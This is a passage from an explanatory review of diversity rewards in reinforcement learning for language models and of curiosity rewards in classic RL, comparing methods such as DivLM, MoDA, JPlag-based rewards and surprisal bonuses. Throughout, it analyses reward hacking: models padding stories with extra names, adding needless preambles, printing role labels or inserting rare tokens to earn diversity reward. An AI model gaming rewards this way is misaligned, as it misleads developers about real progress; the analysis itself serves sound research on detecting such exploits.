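| Both | 45.6 | 62.3 |

The strategy reward seems to account for most of the gain over eight attempts. At all six weights the researchers tried for it, accuracy was between 60.9 and 62.3 per cent, higher than in either run without the reward. The gains on a single attempt are less certain, since they varied between 0.4 and 3.0 points across these weights without a clear trend.

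Over seven benchmarks, SDRL was more accurate than a model trained to use only the solver, by 1.6 points on one attempt and 3.6 points over eight. This fits the idea that several strategies help with repeated attempts, although the two models also used different prompts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with SDRL, partly on problems with data in separate files, reached 69.7 per cent on one attempt, about the same as GPT-5.5.

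The evidence on diversity itself is weaker. SDRL had the highest diversity score of the versions tested, but it rewards that same score. The researchers did not independently count the strategies in the trained models' programs.

### Comparing programs instead of labels

A more direct check would compare the programs themselves. Comparing their outputs is not enough, because correct programs for the same problem should all give the same answer, whatever their strategy. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls programs functionally equal if they give the same output for every input, and notes that their internal logic can still differ.

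Plagiarism detectors such as JPlag compare the code itself. JPlag converts each program into standard tokens. It then covers as much as possible of one program's token sequence with pieces of the other's (*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, 2024). Renaming variables therefore has little effect on the similarity score, and moving an intact block of code should have little effect too. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) shows two programs that differ mainly in their variable names. Their JPlag similarity is 1.00, while their word overlap is only 0.45.

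Larger rewrites are harder to recognise. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares similarity measures on pairs of programs with known differences. One measure uses syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, such as an assignment inside a loop. The paper's own measure, BehaveSim, records the sequence of partial solutions each program produces as it runs, such as partly sorted lists, and aligns the two sequences even if one program takes more steps. The table gives average similarities, where 1 means identical.

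| Measure | Same algorithm, rewritten | Different algorithms, same output | Similar code, different step order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Syntax trees | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Code embeddings (Jina) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Traces of all variables, compared with BLEU | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| BehaveSim | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Three of the six rewritten pairs do the same work with a loop in one program and recursion, where a function calls itself, in the other. Rewarding syntax-tree distance would often encourage this change. Two versions of merge sort had a syntax-tree similarity of only 0.55, slightly below the average for different algorithms. Recording every variable did not solve the problem, probably because the traces include bookkeeping that differs between loops and recursion.

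BehaveSim recognised all six rewritten pairs but failed when the steps were reordered. Two matrix-multiplication programs that differed in the order of their loops had a similarity of 0.32, lower than the average for different algorithms. Filling in a table by columns instead of rows is hardly a new strategy, though Zhang and Lu deliberately count it as different behaviour. BehaveSim also needs a sequence of partial solutions to compare, which some programming problems do not have, as Jangra and Muresan point out.

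### Training against a plagiarism detector

Le Bronnec and colleagues added the average JPlag dissimilarity of a group's programs to the training reward for correctness. In five runs on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, Qwen3-4B trained with this reward solved 97.3 per cent of the tasks within ten attempts, compared with 82.7 per cent when trained on correctness alone. On TACO, a harder collection, the figures were 46.7 and 40.8 per cent. When they trained on dissimilarity without correctness, JPlag diversity rose quickly but accuracy collapsed.

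They also checked for padding and found that the programs were about as long as those from other training methods. The extra variety appeared among correct programs too. In one MBPP run with Qwen3-8B, the effective number of groups of similar correct programs, which gives less weight to small groups, rose from 17 to 81 per task. Short beginners' tasks are unlikely to have anywhere near 81 different algorithms each, so much of this variety probably consists of different ways of writing the same algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that JPlag can give low similarity scores to programs that use the same algorithm.

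In a shorter MBPP experiment, a reward for differences in individual words also raised accuracy within ten attempts from 85.3 to 96.3 per cent. As with DIVER, this improvement does not show that the model learned new strategies.

### Checks that need a running program

In a written mathematical solution, a model can mention a method that contributes nothing to the answer, and a reader has to work out which steps matter. A developer can test a program by removing the suspicious part and running the rest. If a response labelled as a solver program still finds the answer with its solver calls disabled, the label is probably false. If removing a program's 2-opt step never changes the result, the program did not need heuristic search.

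Running a program can also expose code that looks important but has no effect on the result. Zhang and Lu describe two generated programs that planned a round trip and seemed to use different scoring rules. In one, a bug set an extra term to zero, and in the other, distance outweighed everything else, so both programs chose the nearest unvisited city. BehaveSim grouped them together, while a measure based on their code kept them apart.

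Running times would be more informative if developers measured how they grow with the size of the problem. For a round trip through 15 cities, trying every order from a fixed start means checking about 87 billion routes, while the standard dynamic-programming method takes roughly 7 million steps. An unused library adds about the same delay at every size, so it would not produce such a difference in growth. A model could still add useless work that grows with the input, so developers would also need to test the program with parts of the code removed.

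## Stories and other open-ended writing

A short story has no final answer for a program to check. Its quality score has to come from a language-model judge or a reward model, and a model in training can exploit either.

Style also matters more in stories than in mathematics, since a story told through dialogue reads differently from the same story told through description. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which studies how training narrows the fiction models write, treats shifts of theme, swings of emotion and breadth of style as part of the task. It argues that word overlap and embedding distance don't specify which properties of a narrative are worth preserving.

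Different measures of diversity can also give conflicting results for the same stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas that people posted online, to compare models at several stages of training. The stories converge in meaning when measured with embeddings, but remain distinct under a test based on logical entailment. Stories with the same plot can contradict each other about names and places, so logical differences may not indicate meaningful variety here.

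### Choosing what should vary

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (October 2026) names four things that should vary: genre, tone, style and named entities, such as characters. Its method, DivLM, trains Llama-3.1-8B on extra fiction and then applies GRPO with ten stories per prompt. A language-model judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy).

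For each of these labels, a story earns the full reward if the number of stories sharing its label fits an even spread. With ten stories and three tones, an even spread has three or four stories per tone. If nine stories are somber and one is humorous, the somber ones earn 0.17 each and the humorous one earns 0.67.

The rule can also make an underrepresented tone rarer. Suppose six stories are somber, three are neutral and one is humorous. The neutral stories earn 1, while the somber and humorous ones all earn 0.67. If nothing else differs, GRPO then makes the humorous story less likely.

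Plot is not one of the four properties. A change of genre probably forces some change in events, but a model could earn much of the reward by retelling the same plot with new names and in different tones and styles.

### The reward for new names

Let Q be the set of names in a story, leaving out any that appear in the prompt. For each name ν, g(ν) is the number of stories in the group that contain it, and G is the size of the group. The reward is

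name reward = [1 − (1/|Q|) Σ (g(ν) − 1) / (G − 1)]^h

The final method uses h = 5. The reward is 1 if no other story uses any of the names and 0 if every name appears in every story.

Because the formula averages over names, a model can reduce the effect of a repeated name by adding new ones. Suppose a story has three names, and one of them, the heroine's, appears in all ten stories. With h = 5, the reward is (2/3)⁵, or 0.13. If the story mentions seven more names that no other story uses, the reward rises to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, even if those seven characters play no part in the plot.

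The researchers compared this formula with three variants:

- The penalised variant multiplies the reward by exp(−|z|), where z is the number of standard deviations between the story's number of names and the original model's average.
- The exponential variant is exp(−Σ (g(ν) − 1) / (G − 1)). It adds up the repetition instead of averaging it, so extra unique names have no effect.
- The clipped variant replaces |Q| with a limit u when a story has more than u names, where u is the number expected from the original model. It also limits the sum to u.

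| Reward for names | Unique names per group of ten | Repeated names per group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28 | 4.7 |
| Original formula | 62 | 2.8 |
| Penalised | 49 | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 21 | 2.1 |
| Clipped | 26 | 1.5 |

The original formula more than doubled the number of unique names. The penalty reduced the excess but left most of it, probably because dilution can raise the reward by more than the penalty lowers it. If adding three unique names to the story above puts it one standard deviation over the average, its reward is 0.40 × 0.37, or 0.15, still slightly more than 0.13. The exponential variant led to fewer names than the original model used, which makes sense because deleting a repeated name raises the reward.

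DivLM uses the clipped variant. With u = 3, the seven extra names no longer help and the reward stays at 0.13, but renaming the heroine raises it to 1. Clipping therefore prevents a model from gaining reward by padding a story with names, but the model can still gain reward by retelling the same story with a different cast. NoveltyBench would count the two versions as equivalent.

The study counts names but does not test whether the added names made the stories differ in substance. The 62 names could belong to new characters with their own parts in the plot or to people mentioned once. Readers could check by replacing every name with a neutral label and judging whether the stories still differ.

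### Labels, readers and embedding distance

People labelled 100 stories to check the judge. The table shows how often they agreed with one another and how often the judge agreed with them.

| Label | Agreement between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

The overall agreement rates, 91.6 per cent between people and 89.9 per cent for the judge, are higher because they include easier questions about quality, such as whether a story is complete. The judge seems about as reliable as a human reader on genre, tone and style, but the test did not cover how well it extracts names. Two stories with the same plot can also correctly receive different labels.

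The researchers also trained a version with embedding distance as the diversity reward. The table gives the average number of genres, tones and styles among ten stories, calculated from the reported coverage.

| Model | Embedding distance | Genres (of 9) | Tones (of 3) | Styles (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.125 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| After training on fiction | 0.174 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
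| Then embedding reward | 0.230 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Then DivLM's reward | 0.226 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The two rewards led to almost the same embedding distance, but the embedding reward eliminated the gains in tone and style from the fiction training. A developer who looked only at embedding distance would have missed this loss. DivLM's lead in the last three columns is less surprising, since its reward is based on exactly those labels.

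In a more independent test, three human evaluators rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts. They gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for diversity and DQO 2.82. Both methods scored about 4.0 for quality, so the evaluators' tendency to mark down badly written sets cannot explain the gap. But they did not rate the model after fiction training alone, so their scores don't separate the effect of that training from that of the diversity reward.

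### A fixed quality threshold

DivLM's quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and avoids comments such as "Here is your story". A story earns the diversity reward only if it passes at least two. Text scores −1 if it is under 50 words, highly repetitive, incoherent or ungrammatical, or if it contains stray formatting code.

Under this quality gate, a high diversity score can still make up for a failed check. An unfinished story that passes the other two checks and has a diversity score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.57, while one that passes all three checks and has a diversity score of 0.5 gets 1.5. Even so, 98.5 per cent of the trained model's stories were complete, compared with 72.6 per cent of the original model's.

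The starting model must also be able to pass the gate. After the fiction training, the researchers restored the model's ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the weight changes from its earlier instruction training. When they added back 40 per cent or less, the model failed to reach the threshold or to stay above it, and training for diversity failed.

Training also tended to shorten the stories, whereas responses grew longer under DIVER's ungated bonus. The stories may have become shorter because a short story is less likely to reach the 700-token limit and end mid-sentence. Two mild penalties for stories below the original average of 481 words didn't prevent this, and the average fell to 366 words with one and 410 with the other. A stronger linear penalty kept the average at 484.

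### A threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, sets the threshold separately for each prompt. Before training, its method, MoDA, samples five answers from the original model and scores them with a reward model. The threshold is

τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

For example, if the five scores for a prompt are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. If the scores for another prompt are −6, −4, −3, −2 and 0, the threshold is −4.5. A single threshold for both prompts would be too easy to meet on the first or too hard on the second. In both examples the threshold is below the original model's average score, so the gate excludes only poor answers.

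An answer that passes then earns a reward for its distance from the nearest other answer. Each part of the total reward is meant to prevent a different exploit.

| Part of the reward | Exploit |
|---|---|
| Quality threshold | Answers that are unusual but irrelevant or malformed |
| Distance to the nearest answer | One outlier raising the score of a repetitive group |
| Length penalty | Padding |
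| Language penalty | Switching to another language |
| Format penalty | Broken formatting, or printing the role label |

The last exploit is possible because MoDA generates each answer under a numbered role instruction. A model could print the number to make its answers differ without changing their content.

The diversity reward has a weight of 100 and the quality reward has a weight of 1, so protecting quality depends mainly on the gate. To test the gate, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B without some parts of the reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, with and without role instructions, and embedding distance between answers to open-ended questions.

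| Training | Accuracy, no roles | Accuracy, with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Ungated sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Ungated sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

The clearest evidence that the gate prevents collapse comes from a diversity weight of 100, where accuracy with role instructions was 71.6 per cent with the gate and 5.4 per cent without it. However, the ungated sum came fairly close to MoDA at a weight of 1, and it might have done better at weights between 1 and 10, which the researchers did not test. The roles mattered less, since a version that used the same role for every answer reached a distance of 0.239.

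MoDA's accuracy of 73.2 per cent in the table looks doubtful because it is the same as in the main results, where the model trained for twice as long and had a much higher embedding distance, 0.482. If the figure comes from the longer run, the table overstates MoDA's lead in accuracy without roles.

None of these runs removes a single penalty, replaces the nearest distance with an average, or uses the same threshold for every prompt. The researchers say quality drops without the language penalty because the model mixes languages, but they give no numbers. For another model, GLM-4-9B, they had to raise the weight of this penalty at least a hundredfold.

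GLM-4-9B also learned to exploit the reward by beginning answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...". The length penalty did not prevent this, and the reward model did not penalise it. The model's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.30, so they account for about two-fifths of the loss.

The gate may also have worked less well when Qwen3-8B wrote a thinking trace before answering. On open-ended questions, the embedding distance between MoDA's answers was 0.909, close to the 0.993 of the model trained on diversity alone. Answers to the same question normally share a subject, so a distance this large suggests that many were off topic. Quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench, but only from 3.93 to 3.71 on a test of scientific hypotheses.

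This problem does not show up in the headline comparison, which measures the quality of the open-ended answers by accuracy on the general benchmarks. The model answers those benchmarks without role instructions, but its varied answers come from prompts that include them. The comparison therefore shows that the model kept its ordinary abilities, but not that its varied answers were good.

The printed examples show both real variety and odd patterns. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). A reader who wanted six suggestions would still be better off with MoDA's answers, though some of these books are less obvious choices for a list of top books.

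### Emotional arcs and openings

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines how feeling rises and falls over a story (its emotional arc) and what type of opening it uses. Word overlap and embeddings can miss these patterns. Both became less varied even when training used methods designed to preserve diversity.

The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preferences used in training contain implicit signals, which the model exploits and training amplifies. Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end hopefully. The language model can then raise any story's score by giving it a hopeful ending. This exploits the quality reward, and a diversity reward for different wording doesn't prevent it because that reward doesn't measure how stories end.

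DivLM's labels might not prevent this either. A story that begins in grief and ends in relief could get the same somber label as one that ends in despair, and the style label describes the whole story instead of its opening. Counting the arcs and openings in DivLM's stories would show whether they vary when tone and style do.

### When different wording is the aim

Fine-tuning a model on expert solutions can make it worse at other tasks, especially if the solutions are worded in ways the model would rarely produce. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to reword the solutions before fine-tuning. The reworded solutions should stay correct, but their phrasing should be natural for the original model and not follow a single template.

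A program checks each rewrite's final answer, and if it is right, a language model checks the reasoning. Rewrites that pass both checks earn one reward for being likely under the original model and another for diversity. The diversity reward is the amount by which a rewrite raises the average embedding distance among the passing rewrites, or zero if it lowers that average. A rewrite therefore earns it only if its average distance from the others is greater than their average distance from one another.

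With Llama-3.2-3B, removing the diversity reward lowered average accuracy in mathematics from 21.1 to 20.2 per cent. Replacing the gate, which rejects wrong answers, with a softer rule lowered it to 19.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues keep only one rewrite of each solution, so variety among the ten candidates can help only by making the rewrites vary more from one problem to the next. An embedding reward that favours paraphrase does little harm here, because paraphrase is welcome and the gate removes wrong answers. However, the researchers have not compared the language model's checks of the reasoning with human judgements.

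In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) train a model to reply to peer reviewers who criticise a scientific paper. To discourage polite but formulaic replies, they base part of the reward on each reply's distance in meaning from a set of prewritten stock replies. The model as it was before reinforcement learning does the scoring.

All rollouts can earn this reward even if they give the same specific, well-argued reply. Each reply's score doesn't depend on the others, so subtracting the group mean does not weaken the reward as it does with pairwise distance. But the list is fixed, so the model could develop a new template and use it for every reviewer without losing reward.

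He and colleagues report that human evaluators gave their model an average score of 9.57 out of 10, compared with 9.26 for OpenAI's o3. The evaluators rated attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, not whether the replies were formulaic. The researchers also trained versions of the model with each of the other parts of the reward removed in turn, but they report no version without the reward for distance from stock replies, so its effect is unknown. Counting the phrases that recur in the model's replies to different reviewers, with and without this part of the reward, would show whether it removed templates or only replaced them with new ones.

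## The noisy-TV problem and novelty measured against past outputs

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into a similar problem decades before anyone trained language models for diversity. An agent in a maze or a video game may need hundreds of steps to earn any reward, so researchers often add a curiosity reward for finding something new. The agent trains a world model, which predicts what it will observe after each action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to a 1991 proposal by Schmidhuber, in which the curiosity reward is the size of the world model's error:

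curiosity reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns a large reward when it enters a new room, because it can't yet predict what it will see there. As the agent gets to know the room, the error shrinks and other rooms become more rewarding. The noisy-TV problem arises when one room has a television that shows random images. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so the error never falls and watching stays rewarding.

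### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents often did well, and one version outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a test for it.

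Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

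The agent can trigger the randomness itself with the remote control, so it can earn curiosity rewards at any time without getting closer to the goal.

Prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and can be reduced by learning, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that remains unpredictable however much experience the model has. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) adds two more sources of error: a model too limited to fit the truth, and training that fails to find the best fit. A display that follows a rule too complicated for the world model could therefore keep an agent watching just as a random display would.

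### Repairs and their limits

One fix is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. A network learns to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after a step, and the world model predicts only the features this network learns. Those features should contain little about a television that runs by itself. But *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) points out that this fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. Some agents in the maze experiment used such features, and the television slowed them too.

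Random network distillation instead trains a network to predict the vector that a fixed network with random weights produces from each observation, and it rewards the agent for the prediction error. The same observation always produces the same vector, so the prediction target is deterministic. With this reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are very rare. However, a television that never repeats an image keeps supplying observations that the trained network has not seen.

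Other methods reward learning progress, which is the fall in the world model's error as it trains, or subtract an estimate of the error that will remain. For example, suppose the agent records a coin toss as 0 or 1, and always records 1 for a door that leads to the same room every time. The world model first predicts 0.5 for both and later predicts 0.9 for the door.

| Event | Squared error at first | Squared error later | Fall in error | First error minus noise |
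|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

A reward for the error itself treats the two alike at first and later favours the coin. Both alternatives favour the door.

Progress is hard to measure from a single observation. In another 1991 proposal, Schmidhuber compares the error on one observation before and after the model trains on it. If the coin lands on 1 and the update moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.55, the error on that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The agent earns a reward, although its prediction for the next toss has become slightly worse. Bhaskara and Wang describe this single-sample estimate as noisy. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues write that methods based on progress also tend to require too much computation to scale.

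Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise directly by training a network to predict both the next observation and the variance around that prediction. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. In a small grid world with a television that responded to the agent's actions, their agent explored widely, while an agent rewarded for prediction error alone did not.

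Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain on each transition after the world model trains on it. Estimating the size of an error is a simpler task than predicting the observation itself, so the critic can become accurate before the world model does. In a grid world with random transitions, this method produced a more accurate world model than exploration based on prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The environment was deliberately minimal, so the result is weak evidence about complex tasks. The critic's noise estimate also includes anything that particular world model is too limited to learn, so the agent may stop exploring those parts of the environment.

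A different approach defines novelty by how hard an observation is to reach. The agent remembers what it has seen in the current attempt and earns a reward for observations that are many steps away from all of it. An image that appears at the press of a button is only one step away, so it should earn little. But the agent has to learn these distances from experience, so it may misjudge the distance to an image it has never seen.

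### Learning-progress monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure progress without comparing errors on an observation that the model has just memorised. They update the world model at intervals and train an error model to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The reward is

learning-progress reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

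The current model has not yet trained on the new observation, and the error model predicts an average. For the coin, differences between the two terms on individual tosses therefore cancel out over time. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the world model has learned nothing.

The first test of learning-progress monitoring used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. EDT, a method based on the number of steps between observations, kept giving higher rewards for the random pairs.

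In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, agents with the new reward visited an average of 1,348 states across three conditions, 7.6 per cent more than the second-best method. They visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced their view whenever they stood still. These averages imply that they visited about 1,269 in the condition without noise, slightly fewer than EDT's 1,276.

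The researchers also used MountainCar, a simulation of a car between hills. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces its position and speed readings with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited. The ensemble method rewards situations in which the predictions of several world models differ.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
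|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance in steps (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Features the agent controls | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The method that predicts only controllable features explored almost everything when the agent could not produce noise, but almost nothing when it could. Noise reduced exploration least for learning-progress monitoring. Its lead over the ensemble is uncertain, because it is based on five runs per method and is smaller than one standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations. Learning-progress monitoring also explored less than several other methods when there was no noise, so the protection against noise may itself limit exploration.

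### Noise that the model writes itself

Like curiosity rewards, diversity rewards favor unpredictability whether or not it carries useful information. An agent can keep seeing different images by changing the TV channel without getting closer to a new room. Similarly, a language model can make its rollouts differ by choosing at random among ten equivalent ways to introduce a step, without getting closer to a new strategy.

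A language model is more like the agent with the remote control than one that passes a television, because it chooses every token it writes. Restricting the measure to what the model controls would therefore exclude nothing. A language model also gives up less by producing noise. An agent loses time in front of the screen, but a language model can still pass a correctness gate if it answers correctly and then adds irrelevant text, as in DQO.

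The prediction-based fixes don't directly apply to a reward for differing within a group, because that reward compares finished outputs and involves no prediction error that could fall with experience. Eight rollouts in eight different wordings stay equally far apart no matter how often the model has produced such a set before.

In the earlier example, pairs of solutions with the same approach had an average distance of 0.70, and pairs with different approaches 0.76. Subtracting 0.70 from every distance to correct for rewording would change nothing in GRPO, which removes any constant when it subtracts the group mean. The correction would have to differ from pair to pair, which would require knowing how much of each distance comes from wording. Counting the changes needed to turn one solution into another, as a counterpart to steps between rooms, would not help either, because rewriting every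 sentence takes many changes and can leave the approach unchanged.

Some rewards for language models do involve prediction. *CDE* (2025) gives a response a bonus for its average surprisal under the current model, where a token's surprisal is −log of the probability the model gave it. A model that always introduces a step in the same way gets no bonus for that choice. If it picks one of ten openings with equal probability, the choice has a surprisal of log 10, or about 2.3, however long training lasts, because the model cannot predict its own random choice. This is very close to the original noisy-TV problem. *CDE* caps the bonus relative to the size of the task reward, which limits how much noise can add to the reward but does not distinguish noise from a new idea.

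Rewarding learning progress could help in principle. A separate predictor could train on the model's outputs, and the model could be rewarded when the predictor's error falls. Once the predictor had learned that all ten openings were equally likely, choosing among them would earn no further reward. But surface variation need not be random. A model could adopt one new template after another, each easy for the predictor to learn, and keep earning reward while using the same method each time.

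### Novelty against a growing record

Comparing outputs with a record of earlier ones can stop a model from earning the same reward twice, depending on how the reward uses the record. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *DiveR-CT*, which concerns automated red teaming, where one language model learns to write varied test prompts that reveal unsafe behaviour in another. An earlier method, Curiosity Red Teaming, rewarded outputs with a low average cosine similarity to all previous outputs.

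Suppose the record holds 10,000 outputs, and an outlier has an average similarity of 0.20 to them. Its novelty is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. After the model has repeated it 100 times, the average similarity is

(10,000 × 0.20 + 100 × 1) / 10,100 = 0.208

so another copy still has a novelty of about 0.79. An output on a subject that the model has never tried, with a similarity of 0.25 to every item in the record, would earn only 0.75. The model could write more than 660 copies of the outlier before the new subject paid better. The longer the record, the less each copy matters, and Zhao and colleagues observed the earlier method returning to outliers in this way.

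Their replacement uses only the k most similar outputs in the record:

novelty reward = −(1/k) × (sum of the cosine similarities to the k nearest past outputs)

The table compares the two rules, with 1 added to the new reward to put both on the same scale. The assumed values are k = 10 and an initial similarity of 0.40 between the outlier and its ten nearest neighbours.

| Copies already in the record | Novelty, whole record | Novelty, ten nearest |
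|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the new rule, ten copies are enough to remove the reward, however long the record is. The method also has a BLEU-based reward for new wording, which never had this flaw. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any reference contains it, so a single earlier copy gives a repeated output a novelty of zero.

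The nearest-neighbour rule prevents repetition, but as with DQO, a model could still earn the reward by adding irrelevant text on a new subject each time.

*ExTra* (2026) uses a similar record for reasoning tasks. For each prompt, it keeps embeddings of earlier responses and of the other responses in the group, and it rewards novelty only in correct solutions. It adds this reward after GRPO's normalisation, so the normalisation cannot magnify tiny differences on solved problems. *ExTra* interprets each unit of novelty as discovering a correct mode not yet covered by the record. But embeddings define these modes, so a new one may differ only in style or subject.

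### Surprise under a frozen reference model

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) compare responses with the predictions of a frozen reference model. They fine-tuned OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then kept one copy as the reference and trained another with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that they found more stable for responses of around 25,000 tokens.

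For each response, they take the 100 tokens with the highest surprisal under the reference model and average them to get a score s. They then compare the scores of the correct responses to the same puzzle, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (s − μ) / σ, cut off at −2 and 2

total reward = usual reward + 0.1 × z

Wrong responses get no bonus. Among correct ones, the most surprising can gain up to 0.2 and the most conventional can lose as much.

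The researchers freeze the reference because if the current model did the scoring, an unusual method would become less surprising as the model learned it, and the reward for using it would fade. They use only the top 100 tokens because almost all of a long response is predictable. When they averaged over every token, scores for responses to the same puzzle had a standard deviation of only 0.024, compared with 0.276 for the top 100.

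They tested the models mainly on mathematics, although the training contained none. The table gives results as percentages. OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The last column averages scores on four kinds of puzzle used in training.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | Puzzles, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.5 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
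| Worked puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 73.1 | 32 |
| Then GSPO | 2.8 | 29.0 | 75.4 | 64 |
| Then GSPO with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 76.7 | 57 |

On OlymMATH-Hard, the bonus raised pass@32 by 7 points. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since there was only one full-scale run with the bonus and one without. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it missed, and missed 9 that the other model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time. On the puzzles themselves, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 66.7 per cent on one kind but fell from 79.5 to 46.0 per cent on another.

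In smaller trial runs, a model trained with the bonus and one trained with a general reward for randomness in token choice both reached 28 per cent on OlymMATH-Hard, but the model with the randomness reward soon got worse. At that scale, the frozen reference seems to have made training more stable without raising the best score.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's tendency to abandon failing lines of reasoning. They trained a classifier to label passages by function, such as computing, checking or backtracking. Ordinary GSPO reduced backtracking on OlymMATH-Hard from 0.41 to 0.08 passages per response, while GSPO with the bonus kept it at 0.41. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, successful responses were about eight times as likely as failed ones to contain a pattern of trying an idea and then dropping it. But only 3 of the 24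 successful responses contained this pattern, so it cannot directly account for most of the gain.

More backtracking also doesn't necessarily mean more approaches. In one printed solution, the model recomputes the same angle in several coordinate systems before noting that the problem asks for the acute angle between two lines. The backtracking helps, but the failed response from ordinary GSPO uses the same method.

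Odd wording could earn the bonus too. Suppose the 100 least expected tokens in a typical correct response have an average surprisal of 3 (a probability of about 5 per cent). If the model swaps ten of them for tokens with a surprisal of 10 (about 1 in 22,000), the score rises by 0.7. In a group of eight correct responses with the usual spread, this would raise z from 0 to about 1.7 and earn 0.17 of the possible 0.2. Ten rare synonyms or foreign words in 25,000 tokens would probably not change the answer, so the response would still pass the correctness gate.

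Freezing the reference model makes this exploit last longer. A curious agent's world model eventually learns any pattern that repeats, but a frozen model assigns an odd phrase the same low probability however often it appears. Only the comparison within the group limits the reward. Once every correct response contains the phrase, it no longer sets any of them apart, and the model being trained would need something odder to gain more. Training also includes a small penalty for drifting from the same reference model, which discourages unusual wording and unusual methods equally.

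It is unclear whether any of this happened. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the highest-surprisal tokens as decision points in the reasoning, but they do not report which tokens earned the bonus. Their classifier labels passages of 80 to 250 tokens, so a few strange words in a long solution would hardly affect its results.
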